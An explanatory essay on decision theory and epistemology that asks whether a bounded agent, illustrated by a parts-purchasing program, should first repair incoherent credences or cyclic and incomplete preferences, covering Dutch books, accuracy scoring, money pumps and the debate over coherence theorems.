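# Should an AI agent repair inconsistency in its beliefs or in its preferences first?

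## What are inconsistent beliefs and inconsistent preferences?

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act: a person, a company, perhaps a computer program. Its beliefs are about how the world is, or how likely it is to be one way rather than another. Its preferences are about which of the available options it would rather have. Beliefs are inconsistent when no single picture of the world fits them all, and preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options does. Agents with limited time and memory usually have some of each and cannot fix everything, so they (or the people who design them) have to decide which inconsistencies to repair first and which to leave alone.

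A purchasing agent, a program that orders parts for a factory, could have both inconsistent beliefs and inconsistent preferences. One of its shipments will certainly arrive, either late or on time. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the shipment being late and 0.7 to it being on time. These beliefs are inconsistent because the probabilities add up to more than 1. The agent also has three possible suppliers for its next order, and it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are inconsistent because whichever supplier it picks, it prefers another.

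### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most philosophers who study the rules for credences call themselves Bayesians, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences held at the same moment should obey the axioms of probability. These axioms require that no credence is below 0, that a statement that must be true has credence 1, and that when two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

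The purchasing agent breaks these rules. The shipment can't be both late and on time, so the agent's credence that it will be one or the other should be 0.4 plus 0.7, which is 1.1. But the shipment must be one or the other, so that credence should be 1.

Credences are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and incoherent otherwise. The terms come from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he called credences "incoherent" if they expose their holder to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the holder's own credences but together lose money whatever happens.

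Coherence is a fairly weak condition. Credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation are coherent, and so are credences of 0.01 and 0.99, regardless of the evidence. An agent can also have no credence in some statement. On a version of the norm that de Finetti and others defended, such a gap is harmless as long as the agent could fill it coherently without changing its existing credences.

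The other Bayesian norm, conditionalization, governs how credences change over time. Suppose a coherent agent has credence 0.6 that the shipment will be on time, 0.3 that it will be a day late and 0.1 that it will be a week late. It then learns that the shipment has missed its connection and cannot be on time. It drops the first credence to 0 and multiplies the other two by the same factor so that they sum to 1, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio between them stays at three to one because the new evidence doesn't favor either length of delay over the other.

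### Preferences and their axioms

A preference compares two options. Some economists equate it with choice, so preferring tea just means picking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a judgment that one option is better or more desirable, and that this judgment explains the choice. The standard theory puts several conditions on preferences, and three matter most here.

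Completeness holds when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. An agent that does neither has a preference gap. The usual sign of a gap is that a small improvement to one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. If the purchasing agent cannot choose between two suppliers, and still cannot choose after one offers a ten-dollar discount, it was not indifferent between them. Completeness looks reasonable for investment portfolios, but much less so when the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires it. Richard Jeffrey proposed a weaker condition, that the agent could fill its gaps without violating the other axioms, and most decision theorists have followed him.

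An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C. The purchasing agent violates transitivity because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This preference cycle also violates Jeffrey's weaker condition, because the agent has already compared every pair and has no gaps left to fill in. The best-known objection to cycles is that they make an agent a money pump, which accepts a series of trades that are each acceptable by its own preferences but together leave it worse off than when it began.

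Independence concerns options that involve chance. If an agent finds B at least as good as A, it should also find a gamble between B and some third option, C, at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B. The part the two gambles share should make no difference.

The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate independence without feeling foolish. They make two choices between gambles, each decided by drawing one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a gamble that pays 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and one that pays 2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Here many of the same people choose the gamble that pays 2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets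 pay, which is 2,400 dollars in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. Under independence, those tickets should not affect the comparison, and without them the two choices are identical.

### Expected utility

The rule of expected utility combines an agent's beliefs and preferences. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds up the results. It chooses the option with the highest total.

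A change in belief and a change in preference can have the same effect on what an agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent has repaired its credences to 0.4 for late and 0.6 for on time, and is deciding whether to buy backup stock. Buying the stock has a utility of −35, whether or not the shipment is late. A late shipment without backup stops the factory, which has a utility of −100. Without backup, the expected utility is 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0 = −40, so the agent buys. If its credence in lateness were 0.3 instead, going without backup would have an expected utility of −30, and the agent would not buy. It would also not buy if the credence stayed at 0.4 but a stoppage had a utility of −80, since going without would then have an expected utility of −32.

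Where do the utilities come from? Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to extract them from preferences over lotteries. Say that a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. (The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer.)

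Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Continuity means, roughly, that for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as that option.

Their lotteries came with known probabilities, which real decisions seldom do. In 1954, Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities. He started with preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts, and gave axioms under which those preferences determine a single probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function, which represents its desires. No probability function fits the two credences of the purchasing agent as first described, and no utility function fits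 its circular ranking.

The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that an agent could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences and still fail to integrate them. For example, a buyer might believe that a shipment will almost certainly be late and want very much to keep the factory running, yet order no backup stock even though it is nearly free.

### Why a bounded agent falls short

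Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for the rational behaviour possible for organisms with limited information and computing power. Doyle (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, similarly defines it as rationality exhibited by decision makers of limited abilities, and contrasts it with an ideal that requires a complete and consistent preference order and a probability measure. All known agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited computation, memory and time.

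One obstacle is that the probability axioms, as philosophers usually read them, require credence 1 in every logical truth, including those that nobody has worked out. Savage saw that, to comply fully with his own theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports several attempts to account for the cost of thinking. Savage suspected that such an attempt would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

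Just checking for consistency can also take a lot of computation. With one shipment and two possibilities it takes a single addition, but each further independent statement doubles the number of possibilities. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, the psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto (2004) consider 100 simple statements, each true or false. In the worst case, a check has to cover all 2^100 combinations, which would take more than 40 quadrillion years at a million combinations a second. Most people believe far more than 100 things. The psychologists suggest that one way to cope is to keep beliefs in separate compartments and look for clashes only within each, at the risk of missing clashes between them.

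Deciding whether the probabilities assigned to a set of logical statements are coherent is NP-complete, as *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes. This means a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, although clever methods beat brute force in many. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) briefly explains why the problem is at least this hard. If every probability is set to 1, the problem becomes whether all the statements can be true together, which is itself NP-complete.

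Preferences have a similar problem. A buyer with a thousand suppliers has 499,500 pairs to compare, so it will use shortcuts, and sensible shortcuts can produce cycles. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes someone who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless the prices differ by less than 1,000 dollars, in which case they choose the one with the better safety rating. Car A costs 19,000 dollars and has four stars, car B costs 18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs 17,800 and has one. The buyer picks A over B and B over C on safety, then C over A on price. A purchasing agent that compared suppliers this way could easily end up with the cycle described above. Always choosing the cheaper car unless the prices are exactly equal would never produce a cycle, but it is a worse way to buy a car because it gives up any amount of safety to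 save a dollar. Thorstad argues that bounded agents face this tradeoff often, though not always, and in judgments of fact as well as in choices.

### What "first" can mean

Whether an agent should repair its beliefs or its preferences first can mean one of three things. The question may be about order in time. Even if the purchasing agent will fix both its credences and its supplier ranking by the end of the week, the order matters if the first repair affects the second. For instance, better estimates of delivery times could change how the agent evaluates the suppliers.

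The question may instead be about priority, meaning which inconsistency the agent should repair if it can repair only one. For example, it may have time for only one repair before an order goes out tonight. The higher-priority repair need not come first in time. An agent with a free afternoon might start with its credences because they take a minute to fix, but choose the supplier ranking if it could only ever fix one of the two.

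The question may also be which attitude should change when a belief and a preference conflict. Suppose the purchasing agent believes C is the most reliable supplier, cares only about reliability, and still prefers A to C. It can revise its belief about C's reliability, admit that it cares about something else, or rank C above A. Deciding that C is unreliable because it prefers A looks like wishful thinking. But a persistent reluctance to deal with C may reflect bad experiences that the agent never included in its estimates.

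Not every inconsistency calls for repair. To repair one is to change some beliefs or preferences to remove it. For example, the purchasing agent might lower its credence in "on time" from 0.7 to 0.6, or reverse one of its three preferences between suppliers. To tolerate an inconsistency is to leave it in place because removing it would mean sacrificing something more valuable. To keep one on purpose is to refuse the repair even if it required no sacrifice. The car buyer tolerates its cycle, and would presumably switch to a rule that was as good and as quick but had no cycles. A purchasing agent whose ranking combines conflicting instructions from two departments might have reason to keep the conflict visible until somebody with the authority settles it, because a consistent ranking would hide that nobody has decided.

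These choices are practical ones for AI developers because a system's beliefs and preferences can both change, during training and afterwards. Andrews cites work in which language models trained on their own output gave more coherent probabilities, and tests in which models that wrote more reasoning before answering complied better with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also proposes numerical penalties for incoherent probabilities and irrational choices, which developers could apply during training. But he notes that a model can satisfy every axiom, and so have well-defined beliefs and goals, even if both are terrible. For example, a purchasing agent that ranks its suppliers by the size of the bribes they pay might still have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 and a transitive ranking.

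## What does an agent lose when its degrees of belief do not fit together?

Whatever happens, an agent with incoherent credences has credences that are further from the truth than they need to be, and it may also accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Both losses can be measured exactly, and their size depends on how far the credences are from being coherent.

### The Dutch book theorem

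If an agent has credence 0.4 in a statement, its fair price for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise is 40 cents, and it is equally willing to buy or sell at that price. The purchasing agent has credence 0.4 that its shipment will be late and 0.7 that it will be on time, so a bettor can sell it a ticket on "late" for 40 cents and a ticket on "on time" for 70. The agent pays 1.10 dollars and exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 10 cents. If its credences had been 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor could have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected 1 dollar, and the agent would again have lost 10 cents.

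According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's credences violate any of the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that the agent would accept and that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct one for each axiom, using tickets that pay a dollar if a given claim is true. An agent with a credence below 1 in a claim that must be true will sell a ticket on it for less than a dollar, and then have to pay out the dollar. If the agent violates the addition rule, the bettor can use three tickets. Suppose the agent has credence 0.3 that a shipment will be a day late, 0.1 that it will be a week late, and 0.5 that it will be one or the other. The bettor buys the first two tickets from the agent for a total of 40 cents and sells it the third for 50. If the shipment is a day or a week late, the agent collects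 a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The agent loses 10 cents either way.

Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility in passing in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti built his theory of probability around it. The theorem would be a poor argument for coherence if coherent agents were just as exposed, but John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices loses in every outcome. If the prices fit a probability distribution, each bet has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists.

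### How incoherent is an agent?

Credences that add up to 1.9 seem worse than credences that add up to 1.1, but the theorem applies to both. The size of the loss doesn't distinguish them either, because a bettor can take any amount from either agent by raising the stakes. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the loss can measure incoherence only if the stakes are limited.

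Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the bettor's total stake to 1 and calculate the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. They call this the arbitrage profit, and use it to measure how incoherent the forecasts of language models are. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in statement i, and let bᵢ be the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in outcome j, and 0 if it is false. The bettor's profit in outcome j is then

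Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the smallest of these profits, subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve routinely when there are few enough outcomes to list.

The bettor's best plan against the purchasing agent is to sell it half a ticket on each statement. The bettor collects 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55 and pays out 0.50, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

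This number is also the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single credence. The nearest coherent credences to (0.4, 0.7) are (0.35, 0.65), a change of 0.05 in each. Andrews and Sarkar show that the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of 1 always equals this distance. Half of the proof reuses the argument for the converse theorem. If a given set of coherent credences were the true probabilities, the bettor would expect to gain the difference between the coherent credence and the agent's on each ticket. With a total stake of 1, the expected profit therefore can't exceed the largest such difference, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. This holds for the nearest coherent credences too, so no bettor can guarantee more than the distance to them. The other half uses the minimax theorem from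 game theory to show that some set of bets guarantees exactly that much.

A different limit on stakes gives a different distance. De Bona and Staffel allow the bettor to stake up to 1 on each bet, so the bettor can sell the agent two whole tickets for a profit of 0.10. This equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is the sum of all the changes rather than the largest one. The choice of distance also affects which coherent credences are nearest. Only (0.35, 0.65) minimizes the largest change, but (0.4, 0.6), (0.3, 0.7) and every pair between them minimize the sum of the changes. An agent that wants to make a minimal repair therefore has to decide which distance to minimize.

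The choice of measure matters more when there are many credences. If the purchasing agent made the same mistake about ten unrelated shipments, its arbitrage profit under a total limit would still be 0.05, because the bettor would have to spread the same stake over more tickets. With a separate limit for each bet, the sure loss would rise from 0.10 to 1.00. The measure with a total limit reflects only the worst inconsistency, while the one with separate limits adds them all up. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares several betting and distance measures and argues that one matching pair is particularly good for judging a whole set of credences.

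All of these measures can be calculated without knowing what happened, so they are useful for forecasts about the distant future. However, as Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% counts as perfectly coherent. Their measure also depends on which questions the forecaster answers. Asking more questions can raise the measured incoherence but never lower it.

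### Accuracy dominance

The second loss is in accuracy, and it occurs whether or not the agent bets. One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the agent's credence in each statement and that statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. With credences of 0.4 and 0.7, the purchasing agent scores 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85 if the shipment is late, and 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 if it is on time. The table compares some alternatives.

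| Credence in "late" | Credence in "on time" | Score if late | Score if on time | Sure loss (up to 1 per bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.84625 | 0.24625 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0 |

Moving to (0.35, 0.65) improves the score by 0.005 whether the shipment is late or on time. In the usual terminology, the new credences accuracy-dominate the old ones. An agent can see this without learning anything about the shipment.

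We can see why this works if we plot the credence in "late" on one axis and the credence in "on time" on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the two ends of the line are the two possible truths. The Brier score is the squared distance from the agent's credences to whichever end turns out to be the truth. The agent's credences lie off the line, and the shortest path to the line meets it at a right angle, so moving them along that path brings them closer to both ends. By Pythagoras, this lowers the Brier score by the squared length of the path, 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

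De Finetti proved that credences avoid a sure betting loss exactly when no other credences have a better Brier score in every outcome. Konek explains in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that de Finetti thought of the score as a practical penalty, such as a loss of lottery tickets. The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew instead treat it as a measure of how well credences represent the world, and have extended the argument to many other measures of accuracy.

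The guarantee covers very few of the possible repairs. The last two rows of the table are also coherent, but each is worse than the agent's own credences in one of the two outcomes. The only coherent credences that dominate the agent's own put the chance of lateness between about 0.348 and 0.354. A repair outside that range can still be right. If the agent took its 0.4 from the carrier's records and guessed the 0.7, it should keep the 0.4 and lower the 0.7 to 0.6, even though it then loses the guarantee.

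### Is it worth getting closer to coherence?

De Bona and Staffel argue that the benefits of coherence come by degrees. If they are right, a bounded agent has reason to make partial repairs even though it will probably never be perfectly coherent. They look for something valuable that coherent credences provide, and then for a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer provides more of it. The credences in the second row of the table are halfway between the agent's original credences and the nearest coherent ones. Moving to them halves the sure loss and secures three quarters of the guaranteed improvement in accuracy.

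Konek accepts the strategy but thinks that exposure to Dutch books is the wrong measure of practical value. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in each, and moving towards them would steadily reduce his sure loss. Suppose he has to choose between a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the actual chances, the first is worth 3.8 on average and the second 4.6. If Joshua acts on his credence in heads, he chooses the second gamble, but once that credence rises above 1/3, he switches to the first, which is worse. He would do much better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

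Incoherent credences can even guide action better than coherent ones. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are open to a Dutch book, unlike credences of 0.5 in each. But in any choice between two gambles on this coin, acting on the first pair gives an expected payoff, calculated from the coin's actual chances, at least as high as acting on the second, and sometimes higher.

Konek's amendment measures practical value by how much utility an agent gives up by acting on its credences, averaged over the decisions it might face. He proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any such average is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Under such a rule, someone who knows the true probability of a statement expects the lowest penalty if they adopt that probability as their credence. Practical value then behaves much like accuracy, and an incoherent agent can often find a small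 step towards coherence that improves both its accuracy and its practical value in every outcome.

But the agent can't always find a step that is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value. The scoring rules it uses to measure the two have to be similar enough, in a sense that Konek defines, and some popular rules are not. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation. If it measures accuracy with the spherical score and practical value with the logarithmic score, no step is certain to improve both. Konek proves his result only for a statement and its negation, and he does not fully defend the similarity condition.

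The accuracy half of De Bona and Staffel's argument also has a gap. It guarantees an improvement when an agent moves directly towards the nearest coherent credences, but people also want to compare agents who are not on the same path. For example, an agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.62 is much closer to coherence than the purchasing agent, but if the shipment is on time, it has the worse score, about 0.30 against 0.25. The accuracy argument doesn't explain why we should still call that agent better.

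One answer is that a less incoherent agent forgoes a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy. Each accuracy measure in a large family, including the Brier score, has a corresponding measure of incoherence that equals the largest improvement in accuracy the agent could have guaranteed itself. By the Brier score, the purchasing agent forgoes 0.005 and the second agent only 0.0002. Someone who turns down a guaranteed extra 90 dollars seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a guaranteed extra dollar, even if luck leaves the first person richer. But the mathematics doesn't establish that forgoing a larger guaranteed gain is worse. That is a further principle about rationality, and without it, being less incoherent is not always better.

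Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that such comparisons can depend on chance. He describes two agents with incoherent credences about the bias of a coin, who toss it once and update by the same rule. If it lands tails, the agent that was more coherent becomes the less coherent one, though neither has reasoned worse than the other. If it lands heads, the ranking stays the same. The example assumes that the agents don't rescale their credences to sum to 1 when they update, which De Bona and Staffel would not recommend. Babic's objection is to the argument from accuracy, and he finds the argument that partial repairs reduce exposure to Dutch books compelling.

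### Do Dutch books show that anything is wrong?

Very few people meet a bookmaker who knows their credences and can make them bet, and an agent can also refuse. And if the purchasing agent sold the two tickets instead of buying them, it would collect 1.10 dollars and pay out only 1, so its incoherence seems to expose it to sure gains as much as to sure losses. The philosopher Alan Hájek answers this last point by supposing that agents accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. A coherent agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 would then also sell the tickets for 50 and 60 cents and make the same sure gain. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but only incoherent agents can suffer a sure loss.

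An incoherent agent can also lose money without a bookmaker. Ramsey thought the real absurdity was that such an agent's choices would depend on the wording of the options. Suppose backup stock would save the purchasing agent 100 if the shipment were late. On a planning form with a field for the probability of a delay, the agent enters 0.4. It therefore values the stock at 40 and buys some for 35. On another form, with a field for the probability of arriving on time, it enters 0.7. It treats the remaining 0.3 as the risk of delay, values the stock at 30, and sells it for 32. The agent has lost 3 and has the same stock it started with, and neither trading partner had to know its credences.

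How often incoherence leads to a loss depends on the agent's circumstances. A firm that must quote prices and trade with anyone who accepts them has an urgent reason to be coherent, while an agent that never deals with the same question twice may lose nothing by being incoherent.

Avoiding a Dutch book can also be unreasonable, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. If an agent knows that a mathematical statement is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which, a credence of 0.5 seems right. Yet anyone who has worked out the answer can then bet against the agent and be certain to win. The agent could prevent this only by choosing a credence of 0 or 1 and guessing correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for most agents, trying to remove all inconsistencies of this kind would be hopeless and counterproductive.

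Another objection is that an agent that finds each bet fair need not find the set of them fair. Someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus might accept either of two fair bets that cost 2 dollars each, but it would be foolish to accept both and risk having to walk home. Defenders can state the payoffs in units of utility instead of money, or keep the stakes small. The first reply assumes that the utilities of separate bets add up, which is a claim about the agent's preferences. With the second, the agent may decline a bet because of what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

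An agent could lose money because of a reasonable belief or profit from a false one, so even a real loss might not show that anything is wrong with a belief. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, therefore argues that the bets are only a way to reveal a fault in the beliefs. A credence of 0.4 sanctions 40 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1, other things being equal, whether or not the agent ever bets. If someone can work out from a set of prices alone how to inflict a sure loss, the prices are defective, and so is any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all. Christensen also asks us to imagine agents that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought rain more likely than rain or snow, the mistake would surely be in its beliefs.

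Not every sure loss reveals a fault of this kind. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but who gives only 0.8 to the claim that her credence is 0.75. A bettor who can see her credences will buy a ticket on that claim from her for 80 pence and collect a pound. She has made a mistake about herself, but her beliefs don't contradict each other. Mahtani proposes that credences are incoherent only if some set of bets loses whatever the non-logical words in it mean. Charlotte's credences are not incoherent by this test, because she would win if "credence" meant something else. The purchasing agent's are, provided that "on time" just means "not late", because its two tickets cost 1.10 and pay 1 whatever "late" means.

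The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Christensen can leave preferences out of the argument. In a later version, he considers a simple agent that values only money, and values every dollar equally. Its incoherent credences sanction a set of bets that guarantees a loss, so he concludes that those credences are defective in any agent. But the agent's preferences also help determine which bets it sanctions, and the same credences might do no harm in an agent with different preferences. On this view, a Dutch book shows a fault in how an agent uses its beliefs to evaluate options, which is not quite the same as a fault in the beliefs.

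The accuracy argument does better here because it doesn't depend on bets or a desire for money. It does depend on the assumptions that accuracy is what matters in a belief and that errors can be added together. The Brier score adds the error about "late" to the error about "on time", just as the bettor adds up the tickets.

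## What does an agent lose when its preferences run in a circle or have gaps?

An agent whose preferences run in a circle can end up paying for something it already had and could have kept for free. The same can happen to an agent with gaps in its preferences, but those preferences only allow the losing choices, while circular preferences can require them.

### The money pump

The purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose it has a contract with A and will pay $1 to switch to any supplier it prefers to its current one. A broker offers to replace A with C for $1. The agent accepts, then pays a second dollar to replace C with B and a third to replace B with A. It is back to its original contract but has lost $3, and the broker can repeat the same trades.

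As with the car buyer, a sensible rule can produce such preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who prefers the more prestigious of two posts unless the other pays much more. This rule makes the academic's preferences among three contracts run in a circle. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can collect $60 and leave the academic with the original offer.

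The argument assumes that the agent will pay to switch to a supplier it prefers, though a single tiny payment at the last swap is enough. It also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and that it treats each offer as if it were the last.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can do better by reasoning backwards from the last one, which game theorists call backward induction. If it held B, it would pay to swap B for A. Accepting B in the second swap would therefore leave it with A and 3 dollars poorer, so it would rather keep C. Because it knows it would keep C, which it prefers to A, it pays 1 dollar for the first swap and stops there. The broker could still fool an agent that didn't know the offers, but losing to someone who knows more doesn't show that the agent's preferences are faulty.

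Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearrange the offers so that planning ahead leads to the loss. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading. The broker first offers to let it keep A for 1 dollar. If it declines, the broker offers B for free, and if it declines again, C for free. The agent would accept the last offer and swap A for C. Declining the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B, so it would take B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers A even at a cost of 1 dollar. So it pays a dollar to keep A, which it could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

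In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz had already built a pump for agents that plan ahead, in which the broker repeats any offer the agent declines. But that pump works only if the agent keeps trusting its own judgment after making a choice it regards as irrational, which it might well not do. The newer pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. With a long enough chain of offers, the newer pump can also get the agent to pay over a million dollars to keep A, if the agent will always pay one more cent for a supplier it prefers, however much it is already paying.

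A preference cycle can cost an agent money even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the agent has supplier A and knows that it could swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A at a slight discount, with no charge for any swap. It prefers C to the discounted A, so it would stop if it reached C. Knowing this, it would stop at B, because it prefers B to C. It therefore expects that swapping A would leave it with B, and since it prefers A to B, it never starts. It keeps A at full price when three free swaps would have got it the same supplier for less.

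### Sticking to a plan

The agent could also avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to decline every offer, and then doing so. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such a resolute agent, but argues that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness.

Gustafsson considers six ways of being resolute and argues that none of them makes cyclic preferences defensible. If the agent sticks to its plan while preferring to swap A for C, it chooses against its own preference. If it changes its preferences to stop wanting C, it has repaired the cycle and so conceded that the cycle was the problem. If it cares about the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to an old decision after the reasons for that decision have gone.

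Some of this is less convincing for software than for people. Gustafsson doubts that adopting a plan could remove the ability to break it, partly because people who have made plans feel that they can still deviate. But a developer can write a purchasing program that cannot deviate from its plan. Gustafsson also replies that locking in a plan is an extra option, which the original problem didn't include. That is a fair defence of the argument, but a firm that only wants to avoid losses can add the option.

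His arguments depend on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already turned down. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why arguments with such unrealistic assumptions should count against cycles. A purchasing agent that kept a log could refuse to buy back a contract it had just sold, and the original pump would fail. But the log would not help if the broker asked for payment first, because it would still be empty.

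Gustafsson thinks one possible case of exploitation is enough to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on its luck. He doesn't claim that cycles are likely to do harm, but that likelihood matters a great deal to an agent deciding what to repair first. The pumps work only if a broker knows the agent's preferences and controls the order of the offers, and a cycle among suppliers that nobody ever offers to swap may do no harm.

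### Gaps

Suppose the purchasing agent has a gap between A and B, and adding a fee of 10 or 20 dollars to either one wouldn't settle the choice. It has a contract with A. A broker offers to swap A for B, and then to swap B for A with a 10-dollar fee. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A with the fee, so it might accept both swaps. It would then have paid 10 dollars for the contract it began with. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump, where "souring" an option means making it slightly worse.

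The agent might just as well stop at B, in which case the broker has only swapped one contract for another. Gustafsson therefore doesn't base his case for completeness on this pump. He uses it to argue for a principle of caution, then builds another pump that works against cautious agents.

He starts from the claim that knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational. If making both swaps is irrational, at least one of them must be. By separability, the second swap isn't irrational, because A without the fee is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A with the fee. So the first swap must be irrational, even if the agent stops at B, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent actually does later. A rational agent will therefore not give up A if doing so might lead to a worse version of A and can't lead to anything it prefers to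 A.

An agent cautious in this way faces four offers, and the trading ends if it accepts one. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of declining | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with a $10 fee | A with a $20 fee, or B | Accepts |
| 2 | A with a $20 fee | B | Might do either |
| 3 | B | A, or B with a $10 fee | Accepts |
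| 4 | B with a $10 fee | A | Might do either |

At the third offer, declining might lead to B with a fee, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so it would accept. At the first offer, declining might lead to a 20-dollar fee instead of a 10-dollar one, and again can't lead to anything it prefers. The agent therefore pays 10 dollars to keep A, which it could have kept for free by declining all four offers.

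A bounded agent can't store a ranking of every pair of options, but Gustafsson argues that it can still have complete preferences, because it only needs a method for ranking two options when it compares them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

### Does any theorem rule out gaps?

AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. These theorems are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't do so is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in no such respect. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem shows this.

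The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage identify the preferences that fit expected utility, but they do not address losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it constrains only credences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pump arguments have debatable premises, and Thornley rejects separability as a claim about how advanced AI systems will behave.

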